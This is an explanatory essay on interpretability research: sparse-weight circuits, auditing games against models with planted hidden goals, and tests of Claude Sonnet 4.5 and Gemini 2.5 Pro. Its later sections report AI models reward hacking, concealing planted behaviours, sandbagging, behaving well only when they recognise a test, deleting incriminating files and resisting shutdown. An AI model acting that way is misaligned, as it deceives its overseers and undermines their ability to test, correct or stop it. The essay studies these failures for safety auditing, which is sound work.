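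Attribution graphs avoid most of these pairs by considering only the features active on one prompt. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that the connections between transcoder features are too noisy to read across all prompts at once, so researchers have to work prompt by prompt.

### Backup parts

When researchers studying GPT-2 Small disabled the heads that copied the name to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over, an effect called self-repair. DeepMind researchers later found self-repair between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Developers had trained that model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so its training hadn't required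 it to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs across several model families, but is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Some of what looks like a backup mechanism is the effect of a rescaling step just before the output. Disabling a head makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

Researchers could catch simple backups by disabling parts of a model in pairs. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form only 10,296 pairs, but Chinchilla's 5,120 heads form about 13 million, not including MLP neurons or groups of three. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that self-repair, combined with heads that push against the right answer, makes even approximate guarantees hard in practice. The commenter adds that to answer one question about a model with confidence, researchers have to show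 that no hidden structure elsewhere would overturn the answer.

### Narrow sets of inputs

The addition network performs only one task, so explaining that task explains the network. Researchers usually find a circuit in a language model by using prompts built on a template, and these prompts cover a tiny share of what the model does. The Chinchilla explanation failed when only the answer letters changed.

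Parts of a large model also do different jobs in different contexts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Testing on more varied prompts helps, but it usually reveals more parts that matter, so the explanation becomes larger as it becomes more general.

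### What the hardness proofs imply

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the search for a circuit, such as finding the smallest set of parts that reproduces a behaviour, are computationally intractable. GPT-2 Small's attention heads alone have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Under standard assumptions, every method will sometimes need a search that grows rapidly with the size of the network. For several versions, even getting close to the best answer is intractable. Checking that a circuit works on one input takes a single run of the network, but no known method can quickly check every input.

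These are worst-case results about simple networks made only of MLP layers. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, but they don't establish that the networks developers train are among them. Many practical scheduling problems belong to equally hard classes, yet software routinely solves large ones because real cases have structure that the worst cases lack. The same work includes proofs that some more modest searches are tractable, such as finding a circuit with at least one indispensable part rather than the smallest possible circuit.

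Because of these proofs, researchers who use a search method to find a small circuit generally can't guarantee that no smaller one exists or that the circuit works on untested inputs. How serious this limit is depends on how much structure trained networks have, which developers can influence through training.

### Training a model with few connections

In November 2025, Gao's team at OpenAI trained new models in which nearly all the weights are zero, instead of trying to untangle an ordinary model. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

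The models resemble GPT-2 and typically have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. The team trained them on Python code that larger models had written, much of it deliberately simple. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. It also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero at each point where it measured them. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many of them. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage of this approach is certainty that the interactions are sparse and free of interference.

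To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, an algorithm learned which parts of the model it could replace with their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of roughly 86 per cent on the right answer. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

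The simplest circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

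Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list should look like a flat one. The team predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused an error, as expected. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the researchers had learned something from the small model about models they hadn't analyzed.

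The explanations became less complete as the tasks became harder:

| Task | Parts in the explanation | Connections between those parts and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

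Each took a researcher about a day, and the team chose these tasks because their circuits looked simple. The string circuit is the only one that Gao and colleagues are optimistic someone could understand without knowing the task in advance. Commenting on Gao's forum post announcing the paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels.

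### The price, and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations a second for this on one common chip, against about 60 trillion for everything else. Scattered non-zero weights don't fit into blocks, so sparse models can't use most of that speed. Better software would help, but the team considers it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. The team has also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

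The team therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one. A "bridge" translates between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP block. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions and requires that a run started in one model and finished in the other give nearly the same output as the ordinary model. If this works, the sparse model's readable parts should correspond to something in the ordinary one.

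In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed one channel in the sparse model as if the mark had been single, then sent the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The ordinary models in these tests had only four layers, so the results show that bridges can work but not that they would work on a frontier model. To save computing power, Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged model could be trained only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal.

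### Do the circuits describe the model?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits than an ordinary one on two of three tasks, but the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. Drori then tested whether the search could find circuits that weren't really there, using a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl should continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". A circuit with about 30 parts did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the equivalent real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10. The search had in effect built a new behaviour by removing the right combination of parts.

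A further test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori found the circuits using sentences in which one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model also got 81 per cent right when both people had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Many of the circuits used the second name and failed almost completely on those sentences, which means that anyone relying on them would have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly.

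Drori attributes the problem to the method for finding circuits rather than to sparse training. He also set removed parts to zero, whereas OpenAI's team replaced them with averages, which he thinks might have given more faithful but larger circuits. His results still weaken the claim that small circuits are evidence of understanding, because a search that rewards smallness can produce small circuits by itself.

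Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined individual weights without choosing tasks. They disabled one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. Under their strictest test, they found reliable rules for 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled in a model from Gao's team and 9.6 per cent in a sparse story model, compared with 1.5 per cent in a matching ordinary model and 0.4 per cent in Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights still lack a simple description, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

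Deleting weights after training may not bring the same benefit. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 to 90 per cent of the weights from trained image models. The remaining weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits behind decisions had slightly more parts than before. The comparison with OpenAI's models is loose, because Zhang's were image models and far less sparse, but the result suggests that a model has to be trained to be sparse to develop simpler circuits.

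### Splitting up the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition tries to get similar clarity without training a new model. Researchers write each weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

They train the components so that the sum matches the original weights and only a few are needed for any one input. One version, stochastic parameter decomposition, removes random combinations of the supposedly unimportant components and penalises any change in the output. This addresses the weakness that Drori exposed, because a search can no longer pick one convenient combination to remove. A commenter on his post who works on parameter decomposition says the method now uses an adversary to choose the most damaging combinations.

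The components come from the model's own weights, so researchers don't have to track the errors of a substitute network. The first papers, in 2025, tested the idea on toy models. Goodfire has since combined it with further training to remove German from a language model while keeping Dutch, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim caution that the components might reflect the pressures of the decomposition's own training instead of the model's computation.

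### What small models can teach

Gao accepts that weight-sparse training can't reach frontier models, but thinks it can still be a step toward interpreting them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur across models and use them to make their methods more efficient. His team would like to continue up to the level of GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, and a sparse equivalent would currently take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶. That is at least as much as outside estimates for GPT-4, so the plan depends on making the method much more efficient.

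Nanda's team at Google DeepMind is more sceptical of small models, although he led the work on modular addition and took part in the Chinchilla study. The team thinks that toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models built to have a particular flaw are so artificial that researchers can easily spend time on quirks that don't carry over. It is open to such projects but wants a stronger case for them than for work on current models. It also concedes that some basic topics, including superposition, have stayed relevant through years of change in AI.

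The disagreement is largely about whether large models reuse the mechanisms of small ones. Ordinary models' mistakes on long lists are evidence that they sometimes do. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and ordinary models have trouble with largely the same tokens, though the same text can be difficult for two models for different reasons. However, even networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same algorithm, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Some researchers instead study networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, hoping to prove things about them. So far, methods and hypotheses have transferred from small models to large ones much more often than finished circuits have.

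### The claim about Kimi K3

Balsam, of Goodfire, told The Cognitive Revolution that interpretability's reputation as toy-model research is out of date. His company sells access to its tools, which it built to work on models with around a trillion parameters. He says it has repeated one of its results on two large open models, Kimi K3 and GLM.

In predictive data debugging, researchers run the examples they plan to use for further training through a model and look at which features they activate. Those features predict fairly well what the training will reinforce. If an unwanted feature appears, researchers can remove the examples responsible or penalise the feature during training. Goodfire found that the two worked about equally well.

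If outsiders can confirm it, this would be a useful application near frontier scale. But it requires only features that predict the effects of training, and researchers can identify those without knowing how the features combine to produce an answer.

Balsam describes a strange answer that had a simple explanation. Language models consistently say yes when asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this to one neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Strengthening it corrected the answer, with no side effects that the company noticed. Some mistakes in language models may therefore have small, local causes. Balsam calls this kind of steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a part matters without making the model use it properly on its own.

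## Does looking inside find problems that outside testing misses?

When a language model gives bad advice about drink-driving, the problem is visible in its answers, so outside testing can find it. Other problems may be harder to find because they appear only in situations nobody has tried or because the model conceals them. To test whether internal methods help auditors find these problems, researchers need a model whose problem they already know, auditors who haven't been told what it is, and a comparison group of auditors who work only from the model's answers.

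### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in March 2025. They gave a language model a hidden goal of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers want. They planted the goal partly through specially written documents, then trained the model to resist attempts to make it admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

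It is unclear how much interpretability contributed to this success. SAEs helped investigators extract the goal, but Nanda's team at DeepMind points out that they also had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A company can search the training data this way when it audits its own model, but an outside auditor usually can't, and a goal that arose by accident might not have come from any such documents. Investigators also introduced a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may still produce it when writing as the user.

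People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and it too uncovered the hidden goal. In one investigation, it used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

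Outside testing did fail in another 2025 game, in which Taylor and colleagues studied models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access (seeing only prompts and answers) wasn't enough to identify these models. This doesn't establish whether looking inside them would have been enough.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

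Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models instead of one or two. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some copies flattered every user, others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the copies not to confess. The milder one gave a copy discreet answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

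The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The team ran it 16 times on each target with each tool, for 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | Internal access? | Success rate |
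|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the target's answer, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a second model | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | No | 30.9% |
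| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The benefit of the five internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents, with milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations, also with the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

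These differences are small. Each of the four groups has 14 models and 224 runs per tool, so 3.5 points is about 8 runs, or half the runs on a single behaviour. A single behaviour can also produce most of a gain. One behaviour was scepticism of AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific legislation. On the version with documents and milder concealment, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. Those 13 extra successes add 5.8 points to the oracle's average for the group.

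The better outside tools also found this behaviour, so this is not a clear case of internal methods finding something that outside testing missed. Text completion and forced first words, each with a second model's help, both succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs. The team had also tuned its tools on this behaviour and five others, so the results may overstate how well all the tools work.

None of the internal tools helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Having the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had planted it. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

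### Useful evidence that the auditor didn't use

A tool's success rate also depends on the auditor. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditing agent followed it with general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did more harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which wasted the agent's time.

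The agent also underused outside tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The second model raised success so much partly because it generated varied prompts itself, so the agent didn't have to think of them. A more capable auditor might therefore get more from the internal tools, but we can't yet tell from AuditBench how much more. For now, a company with a limited audit budget would do better to spend it first on generating many varied prompts.

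### Why planted problems may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that can change each of the model's weight matrices in at most 64 independent directions. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so the adapter can use only a small fraction of the directions available. Anyone with both the original and the altered model can subtract one model's activations from the other's and study the difference. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such differences contain readable traces of the training. An AI agent that compared activations from before and after training inferred what the training was about significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompts.

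That is an advantage of looking inside, but it depends on having versions of the model from before and after the problem appeared, with little else changed between them. A problem that developed gradually over months of training, alongside everything else the model learned, might be spread over far more of the network. Developers could still compare the copies they keep from different stages of training, but those copies would also differ in thousands of ways unrelated to the problem.

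Training on documents leaves another trace, because a model that has read 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour may reproduce one when asked to continue a piece of raw text. Text completion with a second model's help succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and milder concealment. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate for that group was 51.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent for models trained on conversations and with stronger concealment. A flaw that arose naturally would be unlikely to have such descriptions in the model's training data.

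The auditor in a game also knows that there is a problem to find and has ten chances to name it. With a new commercial model, nobody knows whether there is a problem, and ruling out each wrong guess takes time.

Planted problems can be harder in other respects. Researchers trained these models to hide the planted problems, whereas a natural flaw may be obvious to anyone who tries the right prompt. Llama also has quirks that can distract an auditor. But the traces that Minder and colleagues found help internal methods in particular. Those methods didn't do especially well on AuditBench, and their results there probably overstate how well they would do on natural problems.

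### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In 2025, Anthropic ran into a problem that nobody had planted while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It never did, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. But in more than 80 per cent of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently after release. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that such awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

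Anthropic's interpretability researchers therefore tried to suppress the recognition itself, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes. They collected 14 directions in activation space that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, for example:

v = h("The following is a fictional scenario.") − h("The following is a real scenario.")

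Here h is the model's activations at the last token. The researchers subtracted a multiple of v at every token while the model worked through a scenario.

Every direction reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test. Some also led the model to misbehave. The misbehaviour rate was 8 to 9 per cent for the most effective and between 0 and 5 per cent for most of the others. Subtracting ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply damage from steering.

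Without internal access, outsiders could have learned from the model's answers that it recognised tests, and that it rarely misbehaved when it said so. But the answers didn't show whether the recognition caused the good behaviour, or whether it mattered when the model didn't mention it. In one scenario, company emails revealed that the AI had leaked the firm's techniques to students and that a compliance scan was coming. The unaltered model refused to delete the files and said nothing about a test. After the researchers subtracted one of the directions, the model deleted them. This suggests that unspoken recognition had contributed to the refusal. However, the altered model didn't discuss the ethics of the deletion at all, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

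The 8 per cent is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in the real world. In 50 scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, against more than 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios involving financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero throughout. An earlier copy of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same suppression, which suggests that later training had improved its behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests.

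A direction might also mix test recognition with something else, such as a tendency to act ethically. The researchers think this is unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. On the earlier copy, though, test recognition, as measured by the natural strength of four of the SAE features, only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

The experiment showed that part of the score of zero came from the model's recognition of tests, and it is hard to see how the answers alone could have shown this. Nanda's team describes the result as interpretability researchers repairing a safety test that had stopped working. "Repairing" is a little strong, because nobody knows which direction gives the right answer. The SAE features took far more work to obtain than the pairs of prompts and did no better.

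The company also used a method that needs less access. It compares the scores that two models give each possible next token and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = new + α (new − old)

If α is 1, a token that scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets a score of 3. When the researchers amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 this way, the model identified tests earlier and more often, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 hadn't mentioned one. An auditor could do this with the two models' output scores, without seeing any activations.

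### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind hoped to find a practical task on which SAEs would beat simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting prompts written with harmful intent. They trained probes on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

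An ordinary linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts than probes limited to a few SAE features. The team had expected the reverse, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and so might pick up coincidences in the training prompts. Its AUC on the unfamiliar prompts was nearly perfect, at more than 0.999. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

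The SAE had also discarded useful information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations, the AUC fell by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. Checking only familiar prompts would have missed almost all of this loss.

SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data, a use the team hadn't set out to test. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Every harmful prompt in the data was an instruction rather than a question, so a probe could have scored well by checking punctuation. The team corrected the data, which also helped the ordinary probe. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), simple methods were about as good as SAEs at exposing such flaws.

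This is a poor result for SAEs, but a good one for probes, which also look inside the model. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every conversation and can detect a problem that developers already know about. It needs labelled examples, though, so it doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful for that kind of open-ended search, although their team decided to work on them less.

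### Gemini and the shutdown message

The same Google DeepMind group solved another puzzle without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model asked for its third problem, it also received a message that its next request would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately, so trying to save its work first counted as resistance.

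| Version of the task | Complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown message arrives only after the work is finished | 100% |

The researchers ran each version 1,000 times. Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, its written reasoning cited a need to finish the problems or avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the instructions didn't make clear which one mattered more, so the researchers specified the priority, and the resistance disappeared. The new instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers had no need to try internal methods, which are expensive to use on a model of Gemini's size.

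The results don't rule out a weak drive for self-preservation. Complete compliance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. When DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions, they worked less well than DeepMind's. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Palisade's study of 13 models over more than 100,000 trials, also found that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instructions were, and that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt.

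A reader of DeepMind's account objected that a clear instruction might merely override the worrying reasoning, in which a model resists shutdown because staying on helps it finish its task. On this view, finding an instruction that prevents one bad action is little evidence about the many others nobody has thought to forbid. A respondent accepted that this reasoning occurs within a given task, but saw no sign in the experiment of a general tendency for models to preserve themselves. They disagree about what the behaviour implies for future models, and tracing the computation in this one would probably not settle the question.

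Test awareness affects this case too. In 33 per cent of the runs in which Gemini didn't comply in the first version, and 89 per cent in the second, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Changing the instructions can't show what the model would do if it took the threat seriously, but the kind of steering Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 might.

### What internal tools add to system cards

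After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. By August 2026, its researchers frequently used tools that read activations when preparing the system cards it publishes with new models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent cards that used these tools to conclude that a model considered its workaround for a permission barrier legitimate, and that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour.

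It is hard to tell how much the tools contributed to such conclusions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, most case studies in system cards don't report what somebody would have concluded from the transcript alone. If the model's written reasoning already suggests that it was hiding something, a matching description of its activations is useful only as confirmation. A description would count as something internal access alone had revealed only if it went beyond the transcript and a further experiment supported it.

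Karvonen and colleagues measured this difference on everyday behaviour. They collected unexpected language model behaviours, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. An AI agent then edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and recorded whether the behaviour became more or less common. In one case, a model misunderstood a function's purpose, apparently because of the function's parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the mistake, and anyone can check this by running the model again.

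The researchers then asked another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also query the model's activations five times with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games. None of them improved the predictions for either target model or for any of the three families of predicting agents, even after many attempts to make better use of the tools.

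The tools sometimes helped. For the misunderstood function, one tool's output described the model as probably generating a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. But other outputs were irrelevant or misleading, and these cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually mentioned the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

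System cards mostly deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations than a coding slip. They also often make claims about what a model believed rather than predictions about edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues accept both points but note that such claims usually imply a prediction. For example, a model's belief that its action was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back without that belief. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are suggestive evidence until somebody tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

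The agents in this study could read activations but couldn't change them. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the most informative results came from subtracting directions and watching what the model did. The two studies are therefore compatible. So far, reading a model's internal state has added little to a careful reading of its transcript, but changing that state has let researchers answer at least one question that they couldn't answer from the transcript.

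### If written reasoning becomes less reliable

The outside methods that did well here had informative text from the models. Gemini wrote why it was reluctant to shut down, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it thought it was being tested. But Anthropic says it has no good way to judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning. Developers may also build models that do more of their reasoning in activations rather than in words. Nanda's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but hard to study before anyone knows what they will look like.

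If the text a model writes became less informative, an auditor who relied on it alone would lose more than one who could also examine the activations. A tool that only confirms the transcript today might then become the main source of evidence. But researchers would also lose an easy way to check that tool, because they often judge a description of a model's activations by whether it fits what the model wrote.

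Some outside methods would still work if a model's reasoning were misleading. DeepMind's final result, that a clearer instruction produced full compliance, doesn't depend on Gemini's reasoning being accurate, although the researchers might have taken longer to find that instruction if the reasoning had misled them. A model that recognised tests without saying so would be a more serious problem, because it could behave well under every version of the prompt.

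AuditBench gives some reason to doubt that internal tools automatically have an advantage when a model conceals its behaviour. The models trained more strongly against confessing revealed less in conversation, yet internal tools did slightly worse on them than chat alone. On those that had also learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. A weak auditor may partly explain these results, and a model trained to avoid confessing isn't the same as one whose reasoning has become unreadable.

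Researchers could test the second situation more directly with today's models. Nanda's team suggests letting only a weaker model, not the investigators, read a model's outputs, to simulate a future system whose outputs people can't evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt in this way. Researchers could remove the written reasoning from the transcript and see whether agents with internal tools then predict better than agents without them.

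## What counts as success short of full transparency?

The success of an interpretability tool depends on what people need from it. A probe that detects harmful prompts can protect a company's users without explaining much about the model, while a correct account of one circuit may not protect anyone. Researchers use at least five standards of success short of full transparency.

| Standard | What researchers must show | Coverage needed | How it can mislead |
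|---|---|---|---|
| Verified predictions | An explanation yields new predictions that come true | One mechanism | Rival explanations may predict the same thing |
| Usefulness | A method beats the best simple alternative on a chosen task | Whatever the task requires | The task may not reflect the real goal |
| Actionability | A finding leads someone to change a model or a decision | Whatever the decision requires | The change may work for other reasons |
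| Debugging | A fast, correct diagnosis of a known failure | Everything that contributes to that failure | A fix may only hide the symptom |
| Diagnosis | A scan finds most of a model's problems without too many false alarms | Every kind of problem that matters | Nobody knows how many problems the scan missed |

Faithfulness tests can support a claim under any of these standards, but a circuit can pass the tests and still be useless.

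### Predictions that come true

Scientists usually trust an explanation more if it predicts something they didn't already know. This standard suits researchers who study networks mainly out of curiosity. One of them, David Bau, argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) treats his view with some sympathy. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cares much more about practical results, but its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also accepts a successful prediction as evidence of understanding.

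One of the team's examples compares a model trained to reason in writing with the base model it was trained from. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model went back over its work. If they supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. They guessed that the base model could already reconsider its work, and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. If so, the base model should reason much better with help on timing alone. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to steer it into reconsidering. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

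An explanation can meet this standard while covering only one mechanism, but the prediction has to be one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. For example, the hybrid might have improved because any extra thinking helps, and steering the base model at random moments would test that. Google DeepMind also wants predictions about behaviour. It considers "steering with this direction increases blackmail" better evidence than "this SAE feature is causally meaningful", which only another interpretability researcher could check.

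A correct prediction can also be unimportant. Nanda's team therefore aims to spend about two weeks on an open-ended project before looking for an objective test of its findings, and advises researchers to move on if they can't find one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, by contrast finds objective tests useful at the end of a project but not much help along the way.

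### Beating the simple method on a proxy task

Nanda's team mostly judges its work by usefulness. A project starts from a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as detecting deception in future models. Nobody can study future models yet, so the team picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A proxy is good only if succeeding at it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

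The case for proxy tasks comes largely from the team's own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The designs improved on this measure, but nobody knew what a reconstruction error meant for anything else, or how small it had to be. The team learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts, where an ordinary probe did better than SAEs.

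In another example, developers can't remove a misleading cue from the training data, such as hints that the model is in training. In the proxy task, every training example contains such a cue, and researchers have to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After trying several methods that failed, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang found they could remove the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

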